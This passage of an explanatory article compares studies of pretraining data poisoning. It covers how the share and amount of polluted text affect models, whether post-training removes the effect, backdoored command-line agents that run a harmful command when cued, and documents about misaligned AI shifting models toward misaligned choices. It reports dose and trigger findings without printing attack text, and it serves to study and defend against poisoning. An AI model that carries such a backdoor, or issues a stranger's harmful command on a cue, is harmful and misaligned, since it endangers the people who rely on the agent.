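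In three of the four rows, the two shifts are within two points of each other even though the share differs tenfold. When the share stays at 0.001%, the shift grows from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which trained on 20 times as much polluted text. Here, the amount of polluted text predicts the shift better than the share does. But the models in each row also differ in size, so some of the agreement between their shifts could come from larger models learning faster.

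The effect also levels off as the share of polluted text rises. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the share from 0.01% to 0.1% added only 0.3 points. Cutting it from 0.1% to 0.001% removed 99% of the polluted text but left nearly 60% of the shift. Halving the polluted text in this range would therefore remove much less than half of the shift.

For general quality, there is a good reason to expect the share to matter. A hidden trigger affects a few special prompts, whereas quality is an average over everything the model might be asked to predict, and every clean document helps to teach it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures the damage as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text,

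$$\Delta(\epsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\epsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the polluted share and the two values of $P$ are the perplexities of a polluted model and a matching clean one. If the damage follows a power law, $\Delta = A\epsilon^{b}$, then halving the share multiplies it by $2^{-b}$. The damage halves if $b = 1$, but falls by only about 29% if $b = 0.5$.

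The paper reports that the slope and height of its fitted curves drift during training and increase with model size. So even for the harm that best fits the premise, the same share of polluted text can do different amounts of damage. The experiments used randomly corrupted text, which probably does more harm per token than fluent posts by agents.

### What survives post-training?

The models people use have been through post-training, which removed most of the slant in Graf and colleagues' experiment. After the researchers fine-tuned each model on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour, the 19-point shift in the largest model fell to 2.6 points. When 0.1% of the text was polluted, the smallest model kept about 40% of its original shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

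After fine-tuning, the amount of polluted text hardly seemed to matter in the largest model. The remaining shift was between 2.3 and 3.3 points, even though the share of polluted text varied a hundredfold. Each company pair had only 20 test comparisons, so differences this small could easily be chance. When the planted text had no conversational layout, the shift disappeared (−0.3 points). This is encouraging because much ordinary web pollution is not laid out as a conversation with an assistant.

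In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a hidden behaviour was much more durable. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with at most 0.1% of the text polluted. They then turned the models into agents that work through a computer's command line. Post-training was clean and consisted of fine-tuning on examples, then training on preferences, then reinforcement learning. Finally, they tested whether a cue would make the agents issue a harmful command.

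They tested two cues. One could occur in a user's ordinary request, and the other was unusual text that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, when 0.1% of the training text was polluted.

| Cue | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
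| Occurs in ordinary requests | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Has to be placed by an attacker | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The training set was the same size for all three models, so the increase comes from the models' size rather than from extra polluted text. In the largest model, the ordinary cue worked 92.0% of the time after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, so the last two stages did not remove the effect. Without a cue, the polluted models almost never issued the command, and they scored within a point of the clean ones on general tests.

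A success rate over 32 attempts looks more alarming than a rate for one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^{32}$, which reaches 92.7% when $p$ is about 8%. Because prompts differ in difficulty, the true average per attempt could be higher, but not lower. Even an 8% chance of running a stranger's command is far too high for an agent that thousands of people use every day.

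Smaller doses were much less effective. Hu and colleagues tested them with the unusual cue and one 4-billion-parameter model per dose. Success fell from 20.0% at a share of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, a 25-fold drop for a tenfold cut. It was slightly higher at 0.0005%, at 1.4%, probably by chance. Because the training set stayed the same size, the share and amount of polluted text fell together, so this result can't show which caused the drop.

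The smallest dose was 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues needed less text than that, spread over 250 documents, to make a 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish reliably. But the smallest dose left only a faint trace of the harmful command in the finished agent, so a more complicated behaviour that has to survive post-training seems to need more than 250 documents.

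The two studies' results probably differ largely because of what post-training covers. A preference for Boeing over Airbus can show up whenever someone asks for a comparison, and fine-tuning on thousands of chats changes how a model answers questions like these. A hidden behaviour appears only with its cue, so if no post-training example contains the cue, the model never issues the harmful command during post-training and the training can't correct it. This would also explain why Zhang and colleagues' models stopped complying with harmful requests, since safety training teaches models to refuse them.

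It would also explain the opposite trends with model size. Larger models may learn more from the same fine-tuning, which would erase a visible preference faster. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are also better at retaining a rare association that post-training doesn't affect.

However, this account doesn't fit all the evidence. The slanted beliefs that Zhang and colleagues planted needed no trigger, yet they survived fine-tuning and preference training in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The three studies used different planted texts, post-training data and measures of success, any of which could explain the conflicting results. To settle this, researchers would have to plant a preference and a hidden behaviour in the same model at the same dose, then put that model through one post-training programme.

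### Text about how AI systems behave

The best evidence on this harm comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, the study of synthetic documents about aligned and misaligned AI. It trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion in mid-training, and tested them on thousands of dilemmas, each with one aligned and one misaligned option.

The researchers varied how many documents about misaligned AI each model read, and when. One model read them throughout pretraining and mid-training, where they made up about 1% of the text. A second read them only in mid-training, also at about 1%. A third read them in a short extra stage at the end, where they made up half of the stage's one billion tokens. The table gives the percentage of dilemmas in which each model chose the misaligned option.

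| When the model read the added documents | Amount | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion tokens | 51% | 27% |
| Mid-training only | 0.5 billion tokens | 67% | 45% |
| Extra stage at the end | 0.5 billion tokens | 74% | 46% |

Neither the share nor the amount of misaligned text predicts these results. The model trained on the documents throughout saw eleven times as much misaligned text as the other two, but it was less misaligned before post-training. After post-training, it was less misaligned than even the model trained on none of the documents. The late doses still raised misaligned choices by about 10 points after post-training.

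The first two models with added documents had the same mid-training text, so the early documents made the late ones less harmful. The paper has no firm explanation, but it suggests that early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to correct. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each kind, so some of the difference may also be due to chance.

A polluted web page that a developer uses in mid-training could therefore have more influence than you'd expect from its share of all training text. But the late dose in this study was half a billion tokens, about 22 times the whole collection of Moltbook posts, and every document in it showed an AI choosing badly in a scenario from the test. The models' scores typically settled early in mid-training, so a smaller dose might have been enough, but nobody has shown how small it could be.

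The effect of the added documents also generalised unevenly. On dilemmas from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the model that read misaligned examples throughout training chose the misaligned option 40% of the time, the same as the model with no added documents. The models that read such examples late in training chose it 60% and 68% of the time.

Text about well-behaved AI had a larger effect in the other direction. When documents about aligned AI made up 1% of the data throughout training, misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, and were at 13% after post-training. Filtering out nearly all discussion of AI instead, about 9% of the pretraining text, lowered the rate only to 31%. The balance between good and bad examples of AI behaviour therefore seems to matter more than the bad examples' share of the whole training set. If so, replacing web pages with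 mathematics problems would lower the polluted share of all text without improving that balance.

In this simple test, the model chooses between two written options. Its choices show what it predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what an agent does over hours of work. The post-training used no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous requests, so a frontier developer's post-training might correct more of the damage.

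### Which of the two training sets is safer?

No public experiment is at frontier scale. All four companies whose training summaries appear earlier use more than 10 trillion tokens of text, about 18 times the largest training set in the table below. The studies' results also conflict on what happens as models grow, so applying them to frontier models is risky.

| Study | Largest model | Largest training set | Effect in larger models |
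|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | 100 billion tokens | Stronger for repeating prompts; no clear pattern otherwise |
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | 260 billion | About the same |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | About 52 billion | Stronger before fine-tuning at low shares; mostly weaker afterwards |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 100 billion | Stronger |
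| *Alignment Pretraining* | 6.9 billion | About 550 billion | Only one size tested |

The newer of the two invented training sets is probably no safer from hidden triggers than the older one. If about 0.35% of the polluted text in the older set taught the same trigger, that would already match the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, and the newer set has more polluted text. Halving the polluted share would do little about this. Post-training might still remove the behaviour, particularly if it is complicated and only a small amount of text teaches it.

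The effect on false and slanted beliefs is harder to judge. Before post-training, the newer model would probably be at least as slanted as the older one, because it reads more polluted text and the effect weakens slowly as the amount falls. But the newer set also has more clean text, some of which may contradict the false claims. This would help more if the developer replaced web pages with good reference books than with programming exercises. Fine-tuning may then remove most of a mild preference from a larger model, although Zhang and colleagues' results are a reason not to count on it.

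The share of web text in a model's training data is close to useless by itself for predicting how much polluted text will distort what the model learns about how AI systems behave. That depends on when in training the polluted text appears and what other text about AI the model is trained on, and the invented example specifies neither. The newer model could be worse off if its developer put recent agent-written pages into mid-training, or better off if the extra synthetic text showed AI systems behaving well.

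The premise that less polluted text means less effect holds best for general loss of quality. The newer set has a lower polluted share, so it should do less damage, though not necessarily in proportion. The damage would be tiny with either set. Hu and colleagues' polluted models did as well as clean models on general tests, even though 0.1% of their training text was polluted, 125 times the share in the older set.
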